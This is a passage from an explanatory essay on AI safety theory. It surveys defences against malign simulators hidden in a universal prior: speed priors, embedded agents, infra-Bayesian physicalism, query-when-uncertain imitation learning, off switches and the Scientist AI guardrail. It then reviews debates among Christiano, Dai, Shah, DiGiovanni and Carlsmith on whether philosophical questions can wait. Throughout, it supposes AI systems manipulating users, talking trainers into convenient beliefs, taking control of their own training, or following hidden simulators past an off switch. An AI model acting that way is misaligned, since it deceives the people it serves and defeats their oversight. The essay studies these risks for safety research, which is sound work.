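Christiano's simulators live in a program that runs for an enormously long time, and the universal prior ignores running time. The most direct defence is to make it count. A simple speed prior, an idea that goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber, divides each program's weight by the number of steps t that it takes:

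$$\text{weight} = \frac{2^{-\ell}}{t}$$

Doubling the running time then lowers the weight as much as adding one bit of length. Even a program that runs a universe for 2^400 steps loses only 400 bits, and the intended hypothesis has to run a universe too. In the invented example, where the simulators led by 50 bits, the penalty would remove their lead only if their program took about 2^50 times as long as the intended one. Their program might even be faster, because the intended one computes every galaxy, while the simulators might live in a small universe and compute only the parts of the user's world that affect her data.

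Cut-off induction sets a stricter, hard limit. It considers only programs of N bits that finish within T steps, and gives them all equal weight. Simple hypotheses still get more total weight, because a program that uses only K of its N bits works whatever the other bits are, so the list contains 2^(N−K) versions of it. If T is too small for life to evolve in any program, the prior contains no evolved simulators. The learner also keeps a version of Solomonoff's guarantee. Its total surprise exceeds that of any predictor within the limits by at most about that predictor's length in bits. This assumes that the programs can only output predictions. On a real computer, a search through vast numbers of untrusted programs might find one that interferes with the machine.

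But a time limit will usually also exclude programs that simulate our own universe, because its physics takes so much computation to run. The surviving programs would then not be scientific theories in the usual sense. The method would work only by searching a huge space of programs until it found one that predicts well, perhaps a more efficient learning program with a better prior of its own.

Someone who only wants good predictions may not mind if the programs that survive a time limit don't describe reality, since scientists routinely use approximations, such as weather models that don't simulate atoms. But scientists judge the simplicity of a theory itself, not of the approximations they use to apply it. And past accuracy is the only reason to expect programs that don't describe reality to do well on new questions, or to have no goals of their own. A time limit removes civilisations that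 have to evolve, but it doesn't remove a fast learner with goals, which was the worry about Christiano's smallest circuits. It also doesn't affect Matolcsi's oracle, which reasons about simulators without running their universe.

### Putting the reasoner in the world

Another approach addresses one cause of the simulators' initial advantage. The universal prior doesn't include the assumption that it is running on a computer, and neither does Hutter's AIXI. AIXI treats its world as a player treats a video game, watching the screen and pressing buttons from outside.

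Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied the most obvious way to put AIXI inside its world. Their "joint AIXI" applies the universal prior to its actions and observations together, as one string, so each program has to account for both. They proved that even in one of the simplest possible worlds, where the agent only sees its last action repeated back to it, there are some sequences of actions for which its predictions never settle on the right answer.

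Rescaling the universal prior's probabilities for the next bit partly fixes the problem. They add up to less than one because some programs stop producing output. If the agent rescales them to add up to one, it eventually learns any computable world that doesn't involve chance, whatever actions it takes. Nobody knows whether this extends to worlds with randomness. The failure may also never occur in practice, since no program can compute the sequences that cause it and joint AIXI might never choose one. Wyeth and Hutter assumed the worst case because AIXI's choices are harder to compute than anything in its hypotheses, so it can't learn to predict itself in the ordinary way.

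Reflective AIXI avoids this problem. Its hypotheses can query an oracle that answers questions about machines, including machines that query the same oracle, so the agent can include itself among the things it considers. Wyeth and Hutter regard it as an excellent approach to embedding, but seriously limited because it still assumes unlimited computing power.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses such oracles to build a general theory of agents that predict their own actions as part of the universe. An agent's predictions converge on the truth if its hypotheses include the true universe, with the agent in it. This condition is called a grain of truth, and much of the paper is about constructing agents that satisfy it.

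They also prove that under a Solomonoff prior, an agent's own behaviour is always some evidence about the rest of its world, because a universe that contains similar agents takes fewer bits to describe. Two copies of such an agent can therefore cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, because each expects the other to choose as it does, even though each would do better by betraying the other whatever the other did. This seems useful for AIs that must work together, but simulators also rely on copies of an AI making the same choice.

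Neither framework obviously removes the simulators' advantage. Both start from a version of the universal prior. An agent that predicts its own actions still doesn't begin by assuming that it runs on a physical computer, and the simulators' program can produce both its actions and its observations, just as the intended program can.

### Which programs is the universe running?

*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) departs much further from AIXI. In its framework, a hypothesis describes the physical world and the outputs of programs together. Suppose a calculator has worked out the thousandth decimal digit of π and shows a 9. The calculator can show a 9 only if the program for the digit outputs 9, so the universe must be running the program. A rock next to the calculator would look the same whatever the digit was, so it is no evidence that anything is computing π.

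A construction called the bridge transform formalizes this test. It takes a hypothesis and works out which facts about programs the physical state depends on. The agent then locates itself by working out which inputs the universe runs the agent's source code on. It doesn't need a separate bridge rule to connect the physical world to its camera, so simulators can't gain an advantage by offering a simpler one.

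The test works only for outputs the agent is uncertain about. If it is sure that 2 + 2 is 4, no physical state is compatible with any other answer, so it has to conclude that rocks are computing 2 + 2. Ordinary probabilities don't allow enough uncertainty. Kosoy and Appel therefore use Knightian uncertainty, in which the agent considers a set of possible probability distributions, without judging which is more likely, and plans for the worst of them.

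This comes from infra-Bayesianism. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy described it as a way to analyse learning when the true environment may not be among the learner's hypotheses. An embedded agent is always in that position, because it can't hold a complete description of a world larger than itself.

Kosoy and Appel illustrate the problem with the usual approach by imagining a towel thrown over a robot's camera. "All the pixels go black" is a very short description of what the robot sees, so a hypothesis in which the laws of physics change when the pixels go black is only slightly longer than the ordinary one. A robot that reasons outwards from its own observations should take that hypothesis fairly seriously. In physical terms, though, a towel over a lens is a complicated and unimportant event, and there is no reason to expect the laws of physics to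 change because of it. The same mistake helps simulators who intervene at a moment that is special only from the AI's point of view.

The framework is far from a finished defence. Kosoy and Appel worked out its basic mathematics for finite cases but did not prove that agents built on it learn any better. Such agents still need a prior over hypotheses, and Kosoy calls finding the ultimate prior for general intelligence "a big open problem".

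The framework also restricts what an agent can want. The bridge transform can show that the universe must be running a program, but it can never rule out that the universe is running others too. If an agent could regard some extra computations as bad, planning for the worst would mean always acting as if the universe ran all the bad ones. The framework therefore requires that running more computations never makes things worse, which Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle.

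Suppose an agent hates red and cares only about whether it sees a red room or a green one. Under the principle, it must still consider seeing the red room at least as good as seeing neither, and seeing both at least as good as seeing only the green one. More generally, the principle implies that the destruction of the universe is always the worst possible outcome, and that creating another world, however miserable, is never bad on balance.

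Most people disagree. If a user wanted nobody to run a simulation full of suffering, an AI built this way couldn't represent her preference, let alone try to satisfy it. (It would at least be immune to blackmail that threatens to create extra suffering.) Kosoy considers this limitation the strongest objection to the framework. A year later, she wrote that every solution she knew "requires biting a strange philosophical bullet", though the framework remained her best guess at how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself.

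### Asking when the models disagree

The simulators' hypothesis and the intended one agree about everything until the decision that matters, and then they disagree. A cautious AI could treat that disagreement as a reason to ask someone. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed a learner that does this. (Cohen is the critic who doubted that simulators could control a program's output.)

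The learner tries to act as a human demonstrator would. It keeps a posterior over models of her and shortlists those with the most weight. A model is shortlisted if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all models ranked above it. The learner takes each action with the lowest probability that any shortlisted model assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the learner asks the demonstrator to choose.

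Suppose two models of the demonstrator are on the list and the question is whether to warn a user about a food additive:

| | Warn | Don't warn | Ask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 | 90% | 10% | – |
| Model 2 | 20% | 80% | – |
| Learner | 20% | 10% | 70% |

If one model assigned probability 1 to a warning from her and the other assigned probability 0, the learner would always ask her, and her answer would rule out the wrong model. Simulators who planned to deceive the learner would therefore lose their influence as soon as they tried to use it, as long as the true model was still on the list.

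Cohen and colleagues prove that it probably will be. Let w be the true model's prior weight, |A| the number of possible actions, and q_t the probability of asking at step t. Then

$$P(\text{true model always on the list}) \ge 1 - \frac{\alpha}{w}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\sum_t q_t^3 \le \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right)$$

The second formula means that the learner asks less and less often. Another result is that anything extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remains unlikely with the learner in charge. This holds however bad the event is, and doesn't assume that the learner can start again after a mistake.

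They tried the method on an imaginary travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The learner chose among 531,441 models of her taste in recommendations, with α at 10^-14, and clients would leave if it became clear that the recommendations no longer followed the pattern they liked. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, about 12,000 of which called for a recommendation, the learner asked for help an average of 487 times per run and no client left. The theoretical guarantee is much weaker, since the bound on the sum of cubes is about 2 × 10^50 if all the models start with equal weight.

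The main difficulty is choosing α, which has to be well below w. Cohen and colleagues say they can't offer general guidance on estimating w, and the malign-prior argument is about this same quantity. If the argument is right, the intended hypothesis may have far less weight than the simulators'. With the simulators 50 bits ahead, the intended hypothesis has about 9 × 10^-16 of the weight. An α of 10^-18 would keep it on the list, but an α of 10^-14 would leave it off, and the learner would follow the simulators without asking anyone.

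Designers could choose a tiny α, but then every model above that threshold can stop the learner from acting. If they set α at a thousandth of w, the true model's prior weight, to keep the chance of losing that model below one in 1,000, the bound on the learner's queries grows with the fourth power of 1/w. For an intended hypothesis of 450 bits, the bound exceeds 2^1800. Kosoy and Appel raise a similar objection to worst-case testing of hypotheses in general. A gap of 500 bits in complexity is a factor of 2^500 in probability, so the threshold would have to be extremely low.

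Cohen and colleagues suggest having the demonstrator make all the choices at first, so that the true model gains weight before the learner relies on it. This works well if most of the wrong models make mistakes early. They also describe a case where it works badly, in which many wrong models each differ from the true one at only a single step, and training removes them one at a time. Simulators who wait for an important decision are worse still, since training on ordinary decisions wouldn't remove them at all.

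The guarantee also requires the true model to be among the hypotheses, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge is often unrealistic. Someone must also be available to answer. In the sealed-room example, the designers want to know today what a woman will conclude after a year of thought, so asking her means waiting the year. Where a person can answer in time, this is the most concrete of the proposals. The intended hypothesis only has to be likely enough to make the list, even if it isn't the most likely one.

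### Refusing to deal

Simulators who want influence have no reason to run copies of an AI that will never do what they want. An AI could therefore adopt a policy of ignoring them, as a government might refuse to pay ransoms. If the simulators can predict this, they won't run the copies, and the AI will be right to think that it probably isn't in one of their simulations.

Resisting is difficult because an AI chooses its policies using its beliefs. To decide that refusing is wise, it needs a model of the situation, including who exists and what they are likely to do, and that model comes from the prior. If the prior favours the simulators by 2^50 to one, an AI that counts simulated and real people equally will refuse only if about a quadrillion times as much is at stake in the real world.

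The AI also has to recognise the influence it is supposed to refuse. A malign hypothesis might not involve a simulator making demands. The AI's model of the world might simply start to predict that every action but one leads to disaster, and to the AI this would seem like any other belief. It can't ignore all its beliefs, because it needs them to act, and its suspicion that some of them are meant to manipulate it is also a belief.

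Building an AI that considers only what its actions cause doesn't help. If the AI believes that it is in a simulation, and that the people running the simulation will reward a certain choice, it will expect that choice to cause a good result.

A policy of refusal is therefore most useful against explicit offers and threats, such as the ten planets in Matolcsi's story. It would also rule out bargains the user might want to accept. It doesn't protect the people in the sealed-room case, who receive the simulators' message as a prediction and don't know anyone is bargaining with them.

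### Leaving the subject alone

Yudkowsky advised keeping the AI from thinking about distant superintelligences at all, unless the AI is meant to run everything by itself. This addresses the versions of the problem in which the simulators gain influence through the AI's own reasoning about them. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* notes that an AI has to predict the simulators' motives in some detail before they can steer it. An AI that designs bridges or reads medical scans doesn't need to study those motives.

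It is less clear how to enforce the rule. A general assistant needs to know about physics, other AI systems and how powerful agents behave, and together these may be enough for it to begin the argument. Yudkowsky also hoped for alarms that would go off when an AI began to imagine distant superintelligences working out how to hack it, but this would require someone to recognise such thoughts inside a neural network. Neither measure helps with a predictor that actually runs the universal prior, because the programs it runs contain the simulators whether or not anything thinks about them.

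He also suggested being wary of designs in which a change in the AI's beliefs about its environment could by itself cause a catastrophe. Suppose an AI stops whenever it concludes that its programmers want it to. If it comes to believe that its programmers are a distant superintelligence, the people in the room can no longer stop it by making their wishes clear. Suppose instead that it stops whenever it receives a signal from a particular switch, regardless of who it thinks is pressing the switch. Simulators may be able to change its belief about who is pressing the switch, but they can't prevent real people from pressing it.

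Such a check lets people intervene without first having to convince the AI that they exist. It doesn't improve the AI's advice, though, and people still have to notice that something is wrong while they can reverse it. The people who took the oracle's advice, for example, might have had a working off switch and seen no reason to use it.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The most detailed recent proposal is "Scientist AI", from the safety organisation LawZero and its collaborators. It is a predictor meant to have no preferences about what happens. Bengio and colleagues want to train it to approximate the Bayesian posterior given a fixed prior and dataset, and to put any goals the whole system needs into separate software that people can inspect.

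The data distinguish facts from claims. If a website says that the Earth is flat, the data record only that the website said so, and the predictor still has to work out whether it is true. This should discourage the predictor from imitating the people who wrote its data, including their goals and deceptions.

Training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning that no part of it may reward a version of the predictor because of what would happen if people used its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning based on real-world results. It even rules out choosing between two versions by their accuracy after release, since a predictor can become more accurate by making the world easier to predict.

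Bengio and colleagues illustrate the formal version with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. Within limits, publishing a forecast makes it come true, so if the predictor says that a rise has a 70% chance, it does. A predictor could steer the number towards 10 by forecasting rises whenever it was below 10 and falls whenever it was above. But the situation is symmetrical around zero, so training has to treat this predictor exactly as it treats its mirror image, which steers towards −10. It can't favor either one for where it sends the number. (The symmetry gives no protection against a predictor that steers towards zero, which is its own mirror image.)

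A guardrail then uses the predictor's own estimates to withhold any answer whose release would raise the odds of some specified harm by too much. The safety theorem concerns the chance that training produces a predictor that is dangerous even with the guardrail:

$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R$$

If all possible predictors are sorted into bands by their distance from the posterior, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. For a mental-health chatbot to damage 100 users over 100 crucial exchanges each, the guardrail would have to be wrong 10,000 times in the same direction. If the errors were independent and each had a 1% chance, the probability would be 10^-20000. The theorem doesn't assume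 independence, and this figure is only meant to give a sense of scale. Nobody can calculate C or R directly. Finding many dangerous predictors in a search would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't confirm it.

The theorem's definition of danger matters most for the malign-prior argument, because it measures the risk of harm by the posterior's own probabilities, not by what would really happen. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a bad prior can make their predictor mistaken, and they assume that the posterior recognises the relevant hazards well enough. If the posterior gives most of its weight to simulators, a predictor that reproduces it perfectly has made no errors. Matolcsi's oracle is such a predictor, and it gives away planets even though it is honest and has no goals.

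They suggest a prior that favours causal models with short descriptions, as the universal prior favours short programs. They call their prior neutral, and argue that models capable of producing a complicated harm should be rare because most models don't contain the necessary coordination. That seems right for harms that somebody would have to write into the model, but it doesn't obviously apply to simulators, whose plans arise from simple laws when the program runs and add nothing to its length.

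Their replies to objections consider a posterior dominated by a hidden malicious agent, though they don't discuss simulators. One of their two reasons not to worry is that a posterior that gives weight to such an agent also gives weight to the harm it causes, so the guardrail will withhold more answers. This works for an ordinary saboteur but may fail for simulators, who can make a harmful choice appear to turn out well. If the designers had defined the harm as a decision that the President later regrets, advising surrender would make regret less likely under the oracle's posterior, and the guardrail would let the advice through.

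Their other reason is that people could find the malicious agent by asking for explanations. The predictor has to state the assumptions behind its more considered answers in plain language and assign a probability to each. If the oracle's advice depended on the claim that the world is a simulation, that claim should appear in the explanation, and the humans could then reject the advice before giving up any territory. This is an advantage over a system that only reports a number. Bengio and colleagues concede that a network might hold beliefs it can't put into words, which would be missing from the explanation.

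The design might also let people exclude the simulators' influence from a particular answer. Adding "you are not in a simulation" to a language model's prompt only gives it evidence that somebody wrote the sentence. The Scientist AI can instead assume a statement is true and answer on that basis. The humans in Matolcsi's story could then have asked how likely the President was to approve of each choice if nobody was simulating them, and the answer would have favored fighting. But they would have had to think of the question, and the predictor's concept of "simulation" would have had to match theirs, which no data could have tested.

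## Must designers settle these questions in advance?

Most of these defences need a fairly good prior, and nobody knows how to choose one. Designers may not have to choose yet, because if an AI is sincerely trying to help, people could build it first and work out priors and anthropics later, with its assistance. Christiano's definition of intent alignment started a long argument about this in 2018, mainly between him, Wei Dai and Rohin Shah.

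### What a helpful AI would do first

Shah liked the definition because it isolates the most urgent difficulty. An AI that is trying to do what people want will make mistakes, but it seems much less likely to cause human extinction. He expected such an AI to realise that it should help people understand their values and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until they did.

Dai agreed that the AI would realise it should help, but thought that helping would be much harder. Dai also objected that "irreversible" presupposes values, since reversing an action means restoring whatever mattered, not every atom. Suppose someone thinks that only reducing suffering matters and that colonising space would spread suffering enormously. Perhaps she ought to spend everything she has on preventing that, in which case any money she spends on something else is an irreversible loss. An AI that doesn't know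 whether she is right can't tell which actions are safe to take in the meantime.

Shah replied that he meant something looser. In his view, the AI should continue the status quo and get approval before doing anything a person would find crazy, much as most employees know which decisions to take to their manager. A commenter, TurnTrout, supported him with experiments, unpublished at the time, in which an AI paid a penalty for changing how well it could pursue various goals. The penalty produced the cautious behaviour he wanted even when the goals were chosen at random. This suggests an AI can have a rough idea of low impact without knowing the right values.

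Reversibility also depends on beliefs, which matters more here. Suppose that better studies of the food additive will take a year, and that if it is harmful, eating it for another year will do permanent damage. The trusting assistant puts the chance of harm at about 4%, so continuing to eat the additive looks to it like a cautious way to wait. The wary assistant puts the chance of harm at about 73%. Both could tell the user to avoid the additive for a year. But if a medicine she needed contained it, stopping might also do permanent damage, and each assistant would have to use its own prior to decide which course kept her options open.

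Dai also worried that an AI much more powerful than the people it consults might corrupt their judgement, which has proved reliable only in a narrow range of situations. The AI might ask them about very unusual plans, give them power faster than their moral views could develop, or persuade them with wrong arguments. To use their judgement safely, the AI would have to break its questions into ones they could handle, and a well-meaning AI might be bad at that.

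Shah thought the AI could take on new kinds of decision gradually, with people answering its questions very cautiously. He saw the remaining problems mostly as social coordination, since people would have to agree that the hard questions needed solving. Dai asked why the same optimism didn't apply to intent alignment, since people could also coordinate to delay AI until they had solved that. Shah answered that delaying AI meant interfering with something already under way, and that people find it easier to accept limits on things they don't have yet. That distinction gets weaker as AI systems come into wider use.

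In his original post, Christiano said he liked broader definitions less partly because they included many subproblems that were much less urgent. He later said he shouldn't have written that, because it was bad to use a definition to set research priorities implicitly. He still wanted a name for the narrower problem, but he didn't think it was obviously a higher priority than the problems it left out. So classifying a bad prior as a failure of competence doesn't show that designers can deal with it later.

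The two parts can also be hard to separate. Dai imagined a perfect imitation of a helpful person that can consult a superintelligent oracle. The imitation carelessly asks questions that set off malign optimisation inside the oracle, which destroys the world. Shah called the imitation well motivated but incompetent, and doubted that the combined system had a single motivation. Christiano said that the oracle isn't aligned when someone asks it such questions, and that the combined system isn't aligned in situations where the person would ask them. On Christiano's view, a system can be aligned for some questions and not for others, so designers would have to know which questions were dangerous before they could call it aligned.

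### An argument from difficulty

Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, generalized the worry. A good long-term future seems to depend on getting right many philosophical questions that people find very hard. An AI could therefore lead to a bad future even if everything else about it went well.

Dai at first saw three ways to avoid this. People could solve the important problems beforehand and build the answers into the AI. They could understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and build that in. Or they could have the AI learn philosophical reasoning from people. Others then suggested stopping technological progress for a very long period of reflection before anyone colonised space, or building AIs that accept correction and protect users who care about philosophy until somebody finds the answers.

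One commenter distrusted any claim, outside mathematics, that there is a limited number of ways to do something. The growth of Dai's list supports the commenter, but a new approach helps only if people can carry it out, and none of these looks easy. Priors and anthropics are a good test case because four of the possible answers apply to them directly: fix the choices now, leave them to the AI, postpone them, or refine them jointly over time.

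### Building in the answers

To fix these choices now, designers would have to specify a rule for anthropic reasoning and a source of priors, such as a reference machine. They could then at least inspect what they had chosen, but they have no agreed answer to build in.

A philosopher who had moved into AI safety later explained to Dai why questions like these are so hard to settle. Understanding one properly requires thinking deeply about at least ten papers, and resolving it would probably require writing a book that few people would read. Derek Parfit spent decades trying to settle the main questions of ethics and convinced very few of his colleagues. In population ethics and decision theory, proofs show that every possible answer has some unwelcome implication, so philosophers choose different answers depending on which implication bothers them least.

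Anthropics seems similar. SSA leads to the doomsday argument and SIA leads to the presumptuous philosopher problem, so designers who built in either rule would also build in its drawback.

Dai's 2019 list, *Problems in AI Alignment that philosophers could potentially contribute to*, shows how much designers might have to settle, including how to reason about distant superintelligences, whether an AI should care much more about a universe that can do more computation, and what correct philosophical reasoning is. One commenter thought philosophers had effectively finished with the last question because nobody could prove one answer correct, and asking for more work on it would only frustrate people. Another wanted philosophers to clarify what an agent is and examine the arguments that advanced AI is dangerous. Dai has since suggested that philosophers should begin by making such problems clear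 to AI researchers and the public, and not necessarily try to solve them directly.

Fixing an answer also makes it harder to correct. *Clarifying 'wisdom'* (DiGiovanni, 2025) discusses this for "updateless" agents, which follow the policy that looked best before they received their evidence. Such an agent can be a reliable partner, because it will keep a promise that has become inconvenient. But it is also stuck with any oversights it made when it chose the policy.

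DiGiovanni's example is a bargaining game in which Bob proposes how to divide some money and Alice accepts or refuses. If she refuses, neither gets anything. Alice is afraid of conflict, so she commits to accepting any offer above 20%. With $100 to divide, Bob can offer her $21. She hadn't considered a policy proposed by Yudkowsky, which is to accept an unfair offer only with a probability low enough that Bob would do better to make a fair one. If $50 is fair and she accepts $21 63% of the time, Bob expects about $49.80 from the low offer, so he does better to offer $50. She would have preferred this policy, but she has already committed to the other one.

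An agent with "open-minded updatelessness" can revise its plans when it discovers new hypotheses or changes its principles for setting priors. This may still allow too few revisions. Suppose an AI commits to doing whatever a maximally wise version of its earlier self would have wanted, and takes "maximally wise" to mean reasoning well with the hypotheses and principles for choosing priors it already has. It may later conclude that ideal reasoners don't use priors at all, but its commitment would still require it to reason as if they did. DiGiovanni therefore suggests allowing any revision that a maximally wise version of the agent would endorse, but it is unclear how to specify this for a real agent. Designers who want to leave the prior open still have to decide what will count as a good reason to change it.

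### Leaving it to the AI

A sufficiently intelligent AI might make those decisions better than its designers. DiGiovanni doubts that designers can rely on this, because of what he calls wisdom concepts. These help define what would count as a catastrophic mistake, but nobody can clearly verify which view of them is correct. His list includes the principles behind priors, anthropics, decision theory and the standards of philosophy.

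He illustrates the difficulty with a fictional AI called AlignedBot, which has mastered everything that objective feedback can teach. Two copies of it are discussing whether to cooperate with superintelligences in other universes. The first estimates a probability of 0.213 that distant superintelligences who love making pointy shapes decide in the same way it does. The second asks why it trusts the principles that led to this number. The first replies that they work, since they have produced accurate forecasts and good results in many different environments. But nobody has observed the superintelligences, so the first copy also needs a reason to extend its principles to them. The second points out that the first uses these same principles to judge what works.

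They think of asking more copies to reflect on the question, but they are already doing that. Then they decide to look up what their developers thought in 2030 and idealise those views, but find they can't say what "idealise" means.

In mathematics, by contrast, many of the results AI systems produced in 2026 came with proofs that a computer could check, so people could know the results were right without sharing the systems' attitudes.

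In the earlier example with 1,000 copies, an AI that accepts SIA gives itself a 91% chance of being simulated, while one that accepts SSA with a narrow reference class gives itself about 1%. More intelligence would help both AIs work out the consequences of their rules, but it wouldn't necessarily make them agree, because each would judge by its own standards which consequences were absurd.

An AI uncertain between such views could try to weight them, but it would need probabilities for that too. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, the recommended way to cooperate with distant agents depends on whether there are objectively correct priors. The AI would beg the question if it assumed either answer when deciding how likely each is to be true.

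Handing the problem to a large population of simulated human minds might be better, since they would at least start with human attitudes. But somebody would have to choose the humans, and DiGiovanni thinks the choice could depend on accidents of history. Competition might also favour philosophical views for reasons unrelated to their merits.

People can't directly observe whether an AI is intent-aligned in the full sense, which might by definition include starting with attitudes its users would endorse. They can see that it hasn't seized power and that it does well on problems with checkable answers, but they can't infer from either how it will reason about simulators. This is a good objection to leaving everything to the AI, but it doesn't show how much people need to work out beforehand, which DiGiovanni leaves open. They might need only to give the AI reasonable starting attitudes, including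 a willingness to change them, rather than a finished theory.

### The next few steps

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026), Joe Carlsmith argues that people can postpone these choices without knowing that the AI will eventually reach the right answer. Carlsmith is a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself. He agrees that a good future probably depends on questions about consciousness, ethics and decision theory, but he denies that people must solve these now, or even know what procedure will solve them. He writes that "we need to take the next few steps well" but don't have to know where the path leads.

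Carlsmith has several reasons for thinking that most of the philosophy can wait:

- People don't need to build an AI they would trust to rule the universe forever. They need one that follows instructions and helps civilisation to handle later problems.
- The most dangerous behaviour, such as killing everyone or secretly copying itself to another computer, is easy to recognise as bad without sophisticated philosophy.
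- People make philosophical mistakes all the time, and life goes on. A mistake is catastrophic only if it sends them down the wrong path more or less permanently.
- An AI that is unsure about a philosophical question can often ask.

These reasons apply to most decisions that depend on a prior. If the trusting assistant underestimates the danger of a food additive, its user may suffer badly, but people can study the mistake and correct the assistant. These reasons apply less well to Matolcsi's oracle, which does nothing that its makers would recognise as dangerous until it is too late to correct it.

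Carlsmith makes exceptions too, and the one he discusses most is manipulation. AIs may soon be able to predict and control people's reactions far better than parents can with children or advertisers with customers. He thinks it would be a catastrophe if they systematically manipulated people, but people have no clear idea where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. The AI can't always ask them, because the situation might be too complicated for anyone to follow or there might not be time. Worse, the AI might know that people's answer would depend on how it described the situation.

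An AI that asked its user about anthropics could have the same problem. The user might favour 1/3 if the AI described the Sleeping Beauty case by counting awakenings, and 1/2 if it counted experiments instead. An AI that could predict these reactions would partly determine the user's answer when it chose how to ask.

Honesty is another of Carlsmith's exceptions, for similar reasons. He also excludes decisions that could lock in a policy, such as one on space colonisation or on governing a world with very advanced AI. In these cases, he says, the AI might at least need reasonable probabilities for the different positions. Finally, he mentions conflict and negotiation, where an AI with the wrong approach to decision theory could do great damage.

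Carlsmith suggests that developers first build AIs that don't go rogue and that can help with research even if their concepts aren't exactly like ours, then use those AIs to prepare for the harder philosophical decisions. He admits that manipulation doesn't fit into this order, because the AIs that help with the research will already be able to manipulate the researchers.

He expects a superintelligence to know how people would reason about a new case if they thought hard about it. His main concern is whether it will be disposed to reason that way itself. Developers can test an AI's judgement about the future on shorter-term forecasts or past events, but they never get this kind of feedback on ethics. He proposes training AIs on good examples of human reasoning, studying how their reasoning carries over to new cases and using AI to help evaluate it. The choice of prior falls between forecasting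 and ethics, because people can test a prior on some questions but not on whether distant simulators control what happens next.

Dai commented that this underestimated the difficulty. AIs might overtake people in most fields while remaining worse at philosophy, and it could then be too late to stop. Human evaluations might also fail once a superhuman system was optimising its answers to please the evaluators. Dai also argued that people disagree so much about philosophy that many of their views must be wrong. Developers would have to either impose their own tradition on everyone or somehow reproduce the whole range of human philosophies, and Dai found neither acceptable.

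The philosopher who explained the difficulty to Dai was more optimistic about AI help. An AI that accepted correction and had no philosophical views it wanted to act on could set out the possible answers to a question, the objections to each, the replies to those objections, and so on. Human philosophers spend whole careers working out a small part of this, and can't fully trust the parts that others have worked out.

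Dai replied that the map grows exponentially. If every claim had three serious replies, a map ten levels deep would contain 88,573 claims, so someone would have to judge which branches to follow. Philosophers who have read the same papers already reach different conclusions. People might be tempted to let the AI draw the conclusions, especially if AI were also speeding up technological progress and raising urgent questions about how to use the new technology.

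Designing an AI to accept correction also leaves open who should correct it. The public might put great pressure on its operators to replace a right answer with a wrong one. One person who discussed this with Dai suggested creating 20 groups of philosophers, later choosing one at random, and acting on its conclusions only after a 30-year delay. That would make lobbying less rewarding, but it wouldn't help with decisions that come up before then or ensure that the chosen group was right.

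### Working it out together

Humans and AIs could gradually improve their reasoning together instead of postponing the question until people are wiser. *Legitimate Deliberation* proposes this as a goal for alignment. It calls reasoning "legitimate" if people ought to trust it. The term covers valid logic and coherent probabilities, but also things like fair procedures and freedom from manipulation.

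The proposal starts from a simpler idea, which is trusting somebody else's beliefs. Alice endorses Bob's probability for a claim X if learning it would lead her to adopt it:

$$P_{\text{Alice}}\big(X \mid P_{\text{Bob}}(X)=p\big)=p$$

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that people should endorse their own future opinions in this way. An AI that did so would have present beliefs equal to the average of the beliefs it expects to have later:

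$$P_{\text{now}}(X)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{now}}\big[P_{\text{later}}(X)\big]$$

Suppose the AI thinks there is a 75% chance that its trainers will eventually give it a 40% estimate for the risk of harm from a food additive, and a 25% chance that they will give it a 1% estimate. Its estimate today should then be about 30%, which is high enough for it to warn the user. In effect, the AI acts on conclusions it expects its trainers to reach later. If it could predict that tomorrow they would wish it had shut down today, it would shut down today.

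Unfortunately, this AI trusts all its future beliefs, however it comes to have them. If it could talk its trainers into the 1% estimate, it could plan to do so, expect to believe 1% later and therefore believe 1% now. It could also take control of its own training and then teach itself that doing so was right. *Legitimate Deliberation* therefore has the AI endorse a future belief only if it expects to reach that belief legitimately. The AI and its trainers have to work together to avoid situations in which the feedback it receives would be untrustworthy.

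Nobody has a complete definition of legitimate reasoning, and according to the post, a simple one is unlikely. The post lists dozens of features that make reasoning more trustworthy, including the use of credible priors. A prior might be credible because it is close to human priors, has done well in tests, assumes as little as possible or is "dominant", meaning that it gives every hypothesis at least some fixed fraction of the weight that rival priors give it.

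These features can conflict. The universal prior dominates every computable prior, but if Christiano is right, it is very far from human priors on questions about simulators. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior is also dominant, yet it can keep an agent doing nothing forever. *Legitimate Deliberation* acknowledges that Solomonoff's theory leaves open the choice of universal machine, and cites the malign-prior arguments as evidence that such choices can matter. So the idea of legitimacy gives people and AIs several considerations to weigh against one another, rather than a prior. Christiano's proposal to learn the prior from human judgements would use only one of them.

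The hope is that an AI that starts close enough to legitimate reasoning will help to bring itself closer. Suppose each round of revision removes a fifth of the remaining error, so that about 11% is left after ten rounds. If each round instead adds a fifth, perhaps because the AI's mistaken ideas make its trainers' ideas worse, the error grows to about six times its original size over the same ten rounds. The argument depends on revision shrinking errors, and nobody has yet shown that it does. The post acknowledges that missing even a few methods of manipulation could be catastrophic.

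A commenter raised a different objection, that the bowl may have no single bottom. People have conflicting ideas about how to resolve their own conflicts, and one person's ideas may vary slightly from day to day. Each set of ideas could improve steadily by its own standards and settle somewhere unacceptable by the others' standards. The commenter recommended making choices that seem legitimate at each step, perhaps choosing a method that will reliably settle somewhere, even though slightly different methods would settle elsewhere. Another commenter expected that approximately legitimate reasoning tends to improve itself, but thought people should try to understand this tendency before relying on it.

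For priors, this means that two groups could each refine their reasoning carefully for years and still give simulators very different weights. Both groups might have succeeded if they wanted priors they could endorse after reflection, but at least one would have failed if they wanted the one correct prior.

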